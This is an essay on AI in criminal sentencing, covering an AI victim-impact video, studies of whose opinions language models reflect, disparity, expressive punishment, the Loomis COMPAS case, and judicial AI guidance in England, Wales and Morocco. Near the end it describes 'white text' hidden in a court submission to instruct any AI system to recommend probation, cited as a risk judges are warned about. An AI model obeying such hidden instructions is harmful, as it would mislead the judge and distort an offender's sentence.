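On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but vacated his sentence, so a judge must sentence him again. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but objected to the synthetic part because it presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him. Disclosing that AI had made the video didn't solve this. The court also held that the video had made the hearing fundamentally unfair.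 It applied this demanding test because Horcasitas had not objected at the time.

The family disagree that showing the video was wrong. In KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), Wales says that the video was meant to humanise her brother, so it was meant to be emotional. Victims' relatives often give emotional statements, and nine relatives and friends had already spoken at the hearing, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Wales is prepared to read the same words herself next time, and the judge would then know that they expressed her belief about what her brother would have said. Prosecutors are appealing the ruling to the Arizona Supreme Court.

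Nobody knows exactly how the video affected the sentence, as the appeal court admitted. Forgiveness normally favours leniency, yet the judge imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. Perhaps the video made Pelkey seem more admirable and his death a greater loss, or perhaps the judge would have chosen 10.5 years anyway. This uncertainty is another problem with evidence that persuades mainly through emotion, because neither side can tell what it needs to answer.

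Both judges knew that AI had produced the material they were considering. Gilbert gave it little weight, while the Arizona judge treated it as a sincere message from the dead man. Knowing the source was therefore not enough to make their responses consistent.

A language model that summarises a file could cause a less dramatic version of the same mistake. Suppose a neighbour in the burglary case tells the probation officer that the victim "probably wouldn't want the child to suffer". If the summary says that the victim wants the child protected, it presents the neighbour's guess as the victim's own wish. A judge can guard against this by requiring every summary to state who said what, and by checking the original wherever someone's feelings could change the sentence.

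### Whose values do the answers match?

Even with a complete and accurate file, two people can disagree about how much the child's needs should count. Developers train language models on text that comes far more from some populations than from others, then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Both steps can affect which moral views appear in the answers.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from US national opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the US public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models' answers matched those of some groups, including people over 65, especially poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not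 remove the mismatch.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). By default, the model they tested gave answers closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from a named country would, its answers moved closer to opinion there but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers.

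*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), by Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, found that how closely models matched people's moral preferences also varied significantly between languages. It tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on dilemmas about whose life to save, and compared their answers with choices made by people around the world in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.

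Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and none of the three studies was about sentencing. A model's preference for saving the young in a road accident is weak evidence of how it would punish a burglar. The studies still give courts a reason to check whether a model's advice changes with the language used. A court that works in two languages could submit the same burglary file in both. If the model proposed probation in one and prison in the other, the offender's sentence could depend on which language the judge used.

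Advice that matched public opinion more closely would not necessarily be better. Most people in a country could favour a punishment that its law forbids, or hold mistaken beliefs about what prison achieves. A mismatch matters more when it is hidden, because a judge may then mistake one group's view for a neutral answer.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

Value pluralism in AI means designing a system to represent several reasonable moral outlooks. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three ways to do this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

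One approach is for the model to present the range of reasonable answers. In the burglary case, it might explain that someone who prioritises the child would choose probation, while someone who prioritises the victim's fear and the seriousness of the offence would choose 12 months in prison. The judge sees both arguments and chooses the sentence. But someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a weak argument can look stronger than it is next to a good one.

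Another way to handle differing values is to let the user or the institution specify an outlook, which the model then applies. A court might ask for the sentence that best serves rehabilitation, for example. The quality of the advice could depend on the outlook, since the models in *MoReBench* reasoned better within some moral theories than others. It also matters who chooses the outlook. If each judge specifies their own values, the advice will match how strict or lenient they already are, and make them more confident in a sentence they already favoured.

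The third approach is to match the spread of views in a population. If 60% of people would choose probation for the burglar and 40% would choose prison, the model would recommend probation in 60% of conversations and prison in 40%. That would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but it would be a bad way to advise a court because two burglars with identical cases could get opposite recommendations by chance. The 60–40 split might be useful information, but judges aren't supposed to base sentences on opinion polls.

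A court is bound by one law, which narrows the choice of values for an AI model to apply. Where the law ranks the considerations, the model should apply that ranking, whatever the public or the judge prefers. But the English statute doesn't rank the purposes of sentencing, so any single answer would depend on a ranking that Parliament didn't make.

Presenting several reasonable answers therefore suits the open part of the decision best, as long as the model first rules out sentences that the law doesn't allow. It also leaves the weighing to the judge. But it may do little to reduce disparity, because two judges shown the same arguments for probation and prison may each choose the sentence they already preferred.

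### Does a smaller gap mean fairer sentences?

Disparity in sentencing is a real problem. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg cites a four-year study from Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases. An offender has good reason to object if the length of a sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

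Ryberg examines a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao for reducing such differences. Judges would enter the relevant facts of a case, and a program would tell them the typical sentence in similar past cases. Judges could depart from it, would be encouraged to do so in very unusual cases, and would have to give their own reasons. The program would then add each new sentence to its data. Chiao expects sentences to cluster more tightly around the old average.

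Suppose two judges would sentence the same offender to 12 and 36 months, and each moves halfway towards the program's recommendation. The table compares three possible recommendations, assuming the just sentence is 6 months.

| Advice | Sentences | Gap | Average | Total excess over 6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 and 36 months | 24 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 6 months | 9 and 21 months | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |
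| 24 months | 18 and 30 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 30 months | 21 and 33 months | 12 months | 27 months | 42 months |

The gap halves in all three cases, whether the advice is good or bad. Advice of 30 months makes the sentences more consistent but raises their average from 24 to 27 months. A court that measured only disparity would count all three cases as equally successful.

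Ryberg's objection to Chiao concerns the row with advice of 24 months, which is the average of the sentences the judges would have given without advice. One offender serves six months less than before and the other six months more, so the total undeserved punishment stays the same. But if 24 months were the just sentence, both offenders would be better treated. Ryberg points out that most retributivists don't believe courts are anywhere near the right level. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential retributivists, has argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes.

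Someone could reply that large injustices are disproportionately bad, so reducing one person's excess prison time from 30 months to 24 outweighs increasing another's from 6 to 12. Ryberg finds this hard to justify. It isn't absurd, but the opposite is also possible, since the first months in prison may be when someone loses their job and home.

### Is equal treatment valuable in itself?

A more common reply is that treating similar offenders alike is fair even when the sentence is wrong. Ryberg asks how much weight this kind of fairness should have. If equal treatment always came first, a court that had given one petty thief 20 years should give the next one 20 years too, which is absurd. If getting the sentence right always came first, making sentences slightly better on average would justify a huge increase in disparity, which someone who valued equal treatment couldn't accept.

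The remaining possibility is to weigh the two against each other. Ryberg thinks this is the most appealing version but notes that nobody has worked out how to do it. He concludes that it is often unclear whether a system that reduces disparity is an improvement.

That conclusion seems right for difficult trade-offs, but equal treatment still counts when the other considerations are balanced. If two ways of sentencing produce the same total injustice, and one makes an offender's sentence depend less on the choice of judge, that is a reason to prefer it. People often weigh values without a formula, and judges do so whenever they sentence someone.

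Equal treatment may also have good effects, such as greater trust in the courts. Ryberg replies that this depends on whether people notice unequal treatment. People are likely to resent a pattern of harsher sentences for a minority group, but scattered differences between judges are much harder to see. Different sentences for equally serious crimes can also do some good, for example when prison would ruin one offender's life but not another's.

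A program could avoid the problem if it learned from the sentences that courts should have passed instead of the ones they did. Someone would first have to decide the right sentence in a very large number of cases. Ryberg notes that with too few cases, the program might group a professional bank robber with a purse snatcher and give a misleading picture of both.

### Which differences are worth keeping?

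Lensen and Betkier argue that courts have a "desirable inconsistency" that people can't currently expect from a computer. Judges can respond to individual circumstances and changing social norms, and can sometimes change the law. They contrast this with undesirable inconsistency, such as bias or the effects of hunger. Lensen and Betkier cite a finding that favourable decisions in some Israeli courts fell to nearly zero before lunch, although other researchers have disputed the explanation.

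Sentences can differ because the cases differ or because the judges do. If one judge gives probation to a burglar with a child and prison to a burglar without one, that is individual treatment, and advice that reduced it would be harmful. If two judges would give the same burglar different sentences, the sentence is, from the burglar's point of view, a matter of luck.

Luck of this kind still benefits the system as a whole in one way, because disagreement between judges shows that a question is open and gives appeal courts competing reasons to compare. A judge who starts giving more weight to offenders' children may turn out to be right, and others may follow. Chiao's proposal leaves judges free to do this, but if most of them move towards the typical sentence and the program then learns from the sentences they give, its data will show more agreement than the judges would have reached independently.

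Advice used by many judges can also spread its mistakes among them. Suppose 20 of 100 judges give too little weight to an offender's child and impose sentences that are 12 months too long, while the other 80 get the sentence right. If each judge hears one similar case, the total excess is 240 months. Now suppose all 100 receive advice that makes the same mistake, and they move halfway towards the sentence it recommends. The 20 harsh judges don't change their sentences, but the other 80 now impose sentences that are six months too long. The total excess rises to 720 months, even though the gap between the two groups has halved. An offender who appeals will also find it harder to show that a 12-month excess is unusual, because most other judges' sentences are now closer to it.

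## Is a sentence shaped by AI advice still the court's own judgment?

Some philosophers think AI advice on sentences would still be open to objection even if it were accurate and unbiased. A sentence is also an act of blame, and it isn't clear that a court blames anyone when it passes on a machine's conclusion.

### Punishment as blame

A parking fine and a prison term are both penalties, but only prison normally carries a stigma. The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained the difference by arguing that punishment expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. *Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 article in the journal Criminal Justice Ethics, builds on his account. A state that left serious crimes unpunished would seem to accept them, and victims would have reason to doubt that their community took their rights seriously. The length of a sentence also expresses the degree of disapproval. A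 burglar who gets 12 months when most get six can infer that the court thought this burglary was worse.

Critics reply that the state could condemn a crime in a public statement without locking anyone up. The article argues that condemnation at the sentencing hearing is still worth having even if they are right. The state might punish people for another reason, such as reducing crime, and the hearing would then add blame without adding harsh treatment. People who reject Feinberg's theory of punishment can therefore still accept the argument about AI.

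The article compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself, while Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by ProTRACTOR, a program that finds the appropriate sentence as well as Judy does. According to the article, Joe's sentences don't condemn anyone, because he has formed no view of what the offenders did. If he gives one burglar a sentence twice as long as another's, he isn't expressing a belief that the first burglary was worse.

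People could blame Joe if he knowingly relied on a bad program, but being blameworthy doesn't make him the author of each sentence. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias that Joe didn't share, its sentences would not reflect his values. He could explain why he uses the program, but not why a particular offender got nine months.

The argument may put too much weight on what Joe is thinking. A minister who reads out an official apology drafted by a civil servant still apologises for the government, even if the minister gave the words little thought. Remorse has to be the offender's own, which is why Michae Win's AI-assisted letters were weak evidence of it. But a court's blame belongs to an institution, so the judge's private feelings matter less. Even so, someone with authority must decide what the government is sorry for before an official apology can be made. If nobody with authority considered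 why the burglar deserves 12 months, it is hard to say whose blame the sentence expresses.

### Meaningful public control

*Justice by Algorithm* takes its answer from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people demand "meaningful human control". A commander's veto over a weapon is of little use if the commander lacks the time, knowledge or confidence to exercise it.

One way to apply this to courts is to require judges to control every sentence themselves, treating the program's recommendation as one consideration and adopting it only for reasons they understand. The article expresses doubt that courts could achieve this, because judges may trust a program too readily, and a program as capable as a judge may be too complex for them to understand. Requiring only that some human have control would be easier, since programmers can decide in advance which crimes bring longer sentences.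 But a private programmer has no standing to condemn anyone on the community's behalf.

The article therefore proposes "meaningful public control", which requires people entitled to act for the political community to keep moral responsibility for every sentence. To do so, they must have both the power and the willingness to make their own decisions. They may be judges or officials who design a sentencing program. The table applies this principle to five arrangements.

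| Arrangement | Does it meet the principle? |
|---|---|
| A judge understands the program's advice and weighs it with everything else | Yes |
| A judge always approves the output of a company's secret program | No |
| A judge always approves the output of a program that public officials designed and understand | It can |
| The same, but the program learned its own rules and nobody can explain them | Probably not |
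| A company builds the program to a strict public specification | It can, if the company has little discretion |

The third row allows Judge Joe to continue as before, which is surprisingly permissive. The officials who designed his program have condemned burglary in general but have never heard of the burglar in front of him, just as legislators who fix a mandatory sentence don't know the people who will receive it. Yet according to the article, condemnation should also fit the circumstances of the person condemned. If the designers never imagined someone breaking in to recover their own stolen bicycle, nobody has decided how blameworthy that is. Public control over the design therefore seems enough only if a judge also looks for circumstances the designers missed.

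A different argument, from the philosopher Tommie Shelby, is that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may have lost the standing to condemn them. *Justice by Algorithm* replies that public control is still worth having in such a state, because hypocrisy is easier to see when officials make the decisions than when a company's opaque program does.

### Reasons that a defendant can contest

Defendants need to know the reasons for a sentence in order to challenge it, and software can sometimes provide more exact reasons than a judge. Suppose a program with published rules starts at 12 months for a burglary, adds three for the victim's fear and subtracts six because the offender cares for a child, giving a sentence of nine months. The defence can challenge each figure. Morgan's judge made a single reduction for several reasons, so nobody could tell how much each reason had shortened the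 sentence.

In a fully automated court, however, a lawyer could correct the facts entered into the program, but nobody in the room could decide that six months was too little for the child. If the AI only advises, the judge can still decide that. This advantage is lost if the judge accepts a recommendation of 12 months and then writes reasons to fit it. The defence would then be attacking reasons that had played no part in the choice of sentence.

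Human judges don't fully meet the standard either. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* points out that a judge's brain is also a black box, because judges can explain only the factors they consciously considered. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who argue that people demand more transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

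A judge's stated reasons can be useful even if they don't reveal everything that influenced the judge. An appeal court can check whether they justify the sentence. It could do the same with reasons written by a language model, so this use of reasons doesn't by itself favour human judges. But a judge who gives a reason in public also accepts a commitment. If the judge reduces one burglar's sentence because the burglar has a child, the next burglar with a child can demand the same reduction or an explanation. A chatbot that changes its advice when someone rewords the question has made no such commitment.

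It would also be unfair to hold a tool to a stricter standard than a judge without giving a reason. Canadian bail law, for example, lets defendants correct errors in the information about them but doesn't set how much weight a judge must give to a criminal record or stable housing. A right to contest every design choice in a risk tool would go further. A specialist regulator may be better than a trial court at testing whether a 35% estimate is accurate, since few lawyers or judges have the statistical training. But no statistical test can show that the six-month reduction for the child is right, so the offender should be able to argue about it before someone with the power to change it.

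### When the judge and the tool are both wrong

Suppose a burglar's file contains a robbery conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. The system recommends prison because of it, and the judge agrees without checking. If the system had decided the sentence alone, the people who entered the record, built the system and chose to use it would be responsible. Because it only advised, the judge is responsible as well. The judge's responsibility should make advice safer than automation, but it also lets each of these people blame someone else. The developer can say the judge made the decision, and the judge can say experts approved the tool.

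Albright, who studied bail in Kentucky, found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect to be blamed less if they follow the recommendation and the released defendant causes harm. This is plausible, though judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought it was right.

Judges can also use a tool as cover for harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges faced heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, and in pretrial hearings they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive measures. A judge who does this remains in control of the decision, unlike Judge Joe, but misleads the defendant about the reasons for it. If judges mention a score only when it supports detention,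 defendants with low scores may never learn that theirs were given little weight.

Courts already share responsibility for sentences with other people. A mistaken pre-sentence report can lead a careful judge to the wrong sentence, and an appeal court can correct it without deciding who was most at fault. But a court can ask the probation officer who wrote the report what a burglar said and why the officer considered the burglar immature. The developer of an AI system could explain how it works in general but would know nothing about the burglar.

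### Secret methods

Eric Loomis couldn't inspect how his COMPAS score was calculated because the method was a trade secret. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that such secrecy is a barrier to judicial control, because judges can't make a recommendation their own without some idea of why the program reached it. Thomsen replies that a sentencing system needn't be secret, since a government could publish the system's rules as it publishes sentencing guidelines. If the rules were too complex to follow, he would attribute that to the underlying theory of punishment, which a judge would find just as complex to apply.

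This works for the handwritten system he has in mind, but a program that learns from data can be complex for reasons unrelated to any theory of punishment. The difference may explain why Tiarks reaches the opposite conclusion in *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing*. Tiarks examines current and possible future uses of algorithms, mainly in England and Wales, and finds that they increase bias and reduce transparency, making sentencing less fair.

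*Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* argues that people object to opaque algorithms far more often than they explain what is wrong with them. The problem depends partly on who lacks the information. A judge who doesn't know that a score already includes the offender's age may count age twice. An offender who can't see the data can't correct it. Citizens need to know which values the designers chose in their name. Publishing the computer code might not meet any of these needs.

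Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a simple rule anyone could understand, based only on age and the number of previous convictions, predicted as accurately as COMPAS, which draws on 137 pieces of information. Developers sometimes defend complexity as necessary for accuracy, but COMPAS is a poor example of that trade-off. *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency* examines the common assumption that improving either accuracy or transparency must damage the other.

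Secrecy does less damage when a tool supplies one input than when it determines the whole sentence, because the judge can explain the rest. The comparison with a judge's brain is also imperfect, because a company can choose to disclose its tool's weights, while judges can't fully disclose how their minds work. An offender can reasonably object to losing their liberty partly for reasons that someone knows but won't tell them.

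### Should AI be compared with ideal courts or real ones?

Vincent Chiao proposes showing judges the typical sentence for similar cases. He thinks AI should be compared with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. This comparison is useful because it requires anyone who rejects a tool as opaque or biased to explain why the judges it would assist are better.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing: Humans against Machines* accepts that a modest improvement on existing courts is worth having, but proposes legitimacy as the ideal for judging what counts as an improvement. In the Leiden blog post, the same researchers conclude that AI could be very consistent but would be opaque and copy old biases, while human judges are opaque and inconsistent. They still think AI may never be able to address the offender and the victim as one moral agent to another, as a human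 judge can.

A judge who has read the AI's 35% estimate can still look at the burglar and explain what was wrong with the burglary. The estimate doesn't help the judge convey blame, but it doesn't prevent it either. It becomes an obstacle when the judge lengthens the sentence because of it, since the extra months then reflect a prediction and not the seriousness of the crime. The same would be true if the judge had made the prediction without a computer.

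Thomsen's answers on privacy and bias also depend on the kind of system a court uses. He argues that a program written by hand from a theory of punishment needs no large collection of personal data and uses the same facts about the offender as a judge. Software might even protect privacy better than a person reading the file, but he notes that this applies only where the software replaces that person. When the software only advises, the judge still reads the file, and the software processes it too.

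On bias, Thomsen says that such a program can't learn prejudice from past sentences because it doesn't learn from them. If its rules still fell more heavily on a minority, for example because its members had more prior convictions, a judge applying the same theory would produce the same result. That reasoning holds for his imagined system, but a risk score that learned from arrest records could still add its own bias.

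Bracanovic defends tools that help judges and parole boards decide whether to release prisoners early. He imagines a prisoner, Mr Blue, who is refused parole after an algorithm compares him with past offenders. Mr Blue's lawyers object that this is like estimating a would-be pilot's weight from his height instead of weighing him. Bracanovic replies that individual proof matters for guilt, but that any prediction relies on comparison with other people. Identical twins suspected of a 2009 jewellery robbery in Berlin escaped conviction because the DNA matched both and investigators couldn't tell which had been there. If both had been convicted and later sought parole, statistics would have been a reasonable way to estimate their risk.

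Bracanovic bases his wider case on Peter Singer's principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. The prisoner wants freedom and an individual assessment, while members of the public want not to become victims. He argues that at worst a tool will predict as well as judges do and save time, and at best it will predict better. But the Dane County trial found that the bail tool would have done worse than the judge by most ways of counting errors, so his worst case is too optimistic.

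He also suggests that a conviction can reduce the weight of a prisoner's interests. He compares this to Singer's example of giving both available doses of morphine to the earthquake victim in greater pain. But the extra dose goes to the person with the stronger interest, so the example doesn't justify discounting a prisoner's equally strong interest because of who the prisoner is.

The distinction between guilt and prediction is more persuasive, but it also limits his argument. It supports using statistics to estimate whether the burglar will offend again. The same reasoning calls for attention to the individual when deciding how much blame the burglar deserves, because that question is about something that has already happened.

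### When the public wants harsher sentences

Thomsen fears that a government would build harshness into a sentencing system. He bases this fear on what criminologists call penal populism, the political use of the public's desire for severe punishment. He stresses that this desire often comes from uninformed opinions about crime.

A sentence can be under meaningful public control and still be unjust. Officials count as acting for the community partly because their decisions follow its values. If most people wanted burglars to serve three years, an agency that wrote this into a program could satisfy that requirement. The sentence would express the community's blame, but it might still be much too long. *Justice by Algorithm* presents public control as necessary for an acceptable sentence, but not sufficient for a just one.

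Keeping the system advisory would let judges continue to soften harsh policies, but perhaps less often. At present, a judge who imposes six months may have to defend the sentence against a newspaper's view that it is too lenient. If an official system had recommended 18 months, the judge would also have to explain departing from the government's own figure, and a cautious judge might impose a year instead.

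### Does the public accept AI in sentencing?

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use risk scores for people being considered for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), which reports these figures, also describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that compared AI judges with human ones. People generally preferred human judges and saw AI judges as riskier and less permissible. Social approval of AI was slightly higher in cases that centered on fairness, and members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of it more than the majority did.

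Pew asked about a score, while Kim and Peng asked about AI making the decision, so the results don't directly show what people think of a judge who takes advice and then decides. *Algorithms in the court* reports that some earlier studies found people see algorithms as less fair because they lack intuition, while others found that perceived fairness depends on the task. In courts, people tended to trust human judges more, or at least to distrust a fully automated process.

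People facing punishment may sometimes prefer that an algorithm decide it. In an experimental game, players could contribute to a shared fund and faced penalties for breaking the rules. Serious rule-breakers preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Players rated the two kinds of punisher about equally fair, but rated humans who chose a milder penalty as fairer. That fits the idea that people value mercy from someone who could have withheld it, though losing money in a game is very different from going to prison.

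Surveys like these measure whether people regard a practice as legitimate. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, for example, participants rated the legitimacy of a judge's decision-making process from 1 to 5. People can approve of a practice that is wrong, such as excessive punishment, or disapprove of one because of a mistaken belief, such as that human decisions are easy to understand.

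Public opinion matters more in sentencing than in a technical field like bridge design, where safety doesn't depend on whether people trust the engineer's software. A sentence is supposed to express the community's condemnation of the crime to the victim and everyone else, and it may fail to do so if they think a machine chose it. A judge might prevent that by explaining the sentence personally, but researchers know little about whether this works. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence on AI in justice systems, found that evaluations have focused on efficiency and task performance much more than on fairness, whether people understand what happened to them, or whether they regard the procedure as legitimate.

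People can distrust AI without trusting judges. Kim and Peng's finding about minorities makes sense if some members of those groups expect a human judge to be biased. They would then be making the comparison that Chiao recommends. A court that gave up AI advice to reassure the majority would not give people who expect that bias any new reason to trust its judges.

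## What do courts, lawmakers and AI developers allow?

Courts that have made rules about AI mostly agree that it may help a judge but may not decide the case. They agree much less about what judges must disclose when they use it. Disclosure matters because a defendant can't challenge advice without knowing that the judge received it.

### What happened to Eric Loomis

The best-known ruling on AI advice at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

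COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The pre-sentence report included the scores, with a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecution nevertheless told the judge that the scores were relevant to choosing the right sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the results of the risk tools. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

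Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that COMPAS was unsuitable for decisions about prison, and that judges didn't know which population it compared offenders with. The judge refused the request and said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

### Why he lost

Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. Earlier rulings had protected defendants from secret information in their reports. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought his case was different because he had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 listed answers about his record, including his 12 previous arrests, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

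But correct answers don't guarantee a correct score. Suppose a tool adds two points for each arrest when one point would predict reoffending better. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he couldn't discover that the tool had added 12 points too many.

He also argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It quoted an example from Wisconsin's corrections department of an offender who has never committed a violent offence but will score medium or high for violence because he is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has often failed under supervision. A sentence that depended on the score alone might therefore be unlawful. But the court reasoned that considering the score alongside everything else gives the judge more information to help fit the sentence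 to the person.

His last objection was that COMPAS used his sex. Because the method was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said the software compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing. He had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination, so the court left that question open. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

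### What Wisconsin judges may do with a score

Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS risk scores to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set conditions such as drug testing. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score can't be the deciding factor in judging whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

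These rules are hard to keep apart in practice. If the 35% estimate helps persuade the judge in the burglary case that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the burglar goes to prison partly because of the score. The judge has used the score for a permitted purpose but reached a result that the score wasn't supposed to determine. The judge in Loomis's case also mentioned the scores when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because it believed the judge had given the scores "little or no weight". It based that conclusion partly on what the judge said afterwards.

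The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry these warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it against Wisconsin's population.
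- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the list as new evidence appeared. For example, they could remove the fourth warning once someone had tested COMPAS in Wisconsin.

### Do the warnings protect anyone?

*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal commentary on the case, argues that the court misapplied precedent and that its warnings don't actually protect defendants. The warnings include no instructions for adjusting a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders can't tell whether a black defendant's 8 should be a 7, a 4 or still an 8. The judge could defend ignoring either the warning or the score.

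*Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, found that judges' use of risk assessments varied greatly and that judges who answered a survey were divided about using the tools at sentencing. It also notes that criminal justice has no detailed regulations on what the tools should contain, how experts should review them, or what standards courts should apply to them. Wisconsin's warnings cover some of these problems, but each judge must deal with them alone.

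Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wanted judges to do more. In a separate opinion, she wrote that a judge who considers a risk tool must set out a "meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This would help more than a warning, because an appeal court could check the explanation against the limits on using the score.

But such a duty works only if judges are candid. Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who relies on a score without saying so is therefore safer from appeal than one who explains how it affected the sentence. The defence in Wisconsin can at least see the score in the report and argue about it before the judge decides, but it may never find out that a judge privately asked a chatbot what sentence to impose.

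### What legislatures and the developer required

Some American states have gone further than Wisconsin and required judges to look at risk assessments. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in 2016 that Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results of an offender's risk and needs assessment, and Washington required them to consider risk reports if available, while other states allowed the tools without requiring them. A Kentucky judge who thinks predictions have no place in punishment can still reject a score, but can't refuse to read it.

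Northpointe's 2015 guide to COMPAS encouraged staff to override the computed risk when their professional judgment called for it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with such a tool in about 10% of cases. The guide's advice was sensible, but it would have been easier to follow if the company had disclosed COMPAS's weights.

### Guidance for judges in England and Wales

Chatbots raise a different problem from COMPAS, because a judge can ask them almost anything. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long documents, preparing presentations and handling emails as potentially useful tasks for AI. It recommends against using AI for legal research that judges can't verify independently, and against using public chatbots for legal analysis, because their reasoning is unconvincing.

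No rule deals specifically with sentencing, but several general rules affect it. Judges must not enter private information into a public chatbot, which would rule out pasting in the burglar's pre-sentence report, with its details about the child. They must read the underlying documents themselves, so a summary can't replace the report. They also have to watch for "white text", writing that software can detect but people can't see. A dishonest party could use it to hide an instruction in a submission for any AI system to recommend probation.

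The guidance also warns that chatbots' answers about the law often rely heavily on American and older law. A model trained mostly on earlier material might therefore miss the 2026 rule on suspending short prison terms, which Morgan's judge also missed. A judge who asked a chatbot to check the sentence could then be falsely reassured.

Judges are personally responsible for everything they issue in their name, but they don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If they follow the guidance, they can use AI as a secondary tool without telling the parties.

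In October 2026 the senior judiciary added a position statement. It forbids using AI tools to determine the outcome of a case or to displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A central steering group will oversee all development, testing and use of AI tools in the courts. The statement supplements the 2025 guidance rather than replacing it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

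The two documents limit AI for different reasons. The 2025 guidance discourages using chatbots for legal analysis because they do it badly, an objection that better models could weaken. The 2026 statement rules out letting AI determine the outcome however good it becomes, so even a system that proposed fairer sentences than most judges could only advise.

It is less clear when advice displaces a judge's reasoning. Suppose the judge in the burglary case asks an approved AI tool for a draft, reads it carefully, checks every fact and agrees with its proposal of 12 months. Even then, the AI may have done the weighing. One useful test comes from Sir Colin Birss, the judge in charge of AI policy, who described using ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He said he had given it a task he was about to do himself, where he knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge who has already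 chosen probation could use AI in the same way to help explain the decision, but an undecided judge could not, because they would have no answer of their own to compare the draft with.

### Morocco's assist-only rule

Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary adopted a similar position on 30 November 2026. iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* reports that judges may use commercial AI tools only for preparatory, technical and research tasks, such as finding precedents and summarising or translating documents. They must check every law and precedent against official sources, and they must not upload protected case documents to systems that lack adequate data protection. AI must never replace judges in forming a view of a case or deciding it.

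Morocco gives judges more freedom than England does to use AI for legal research, though both require them to check the results. The Moroccan council also warns of "intellectual or technological dependence", which checking citations won't prevent. A judge could confirm that every precedent in an AI-written draft is real and still adopt the draft's view of how much a child's welfare should count.

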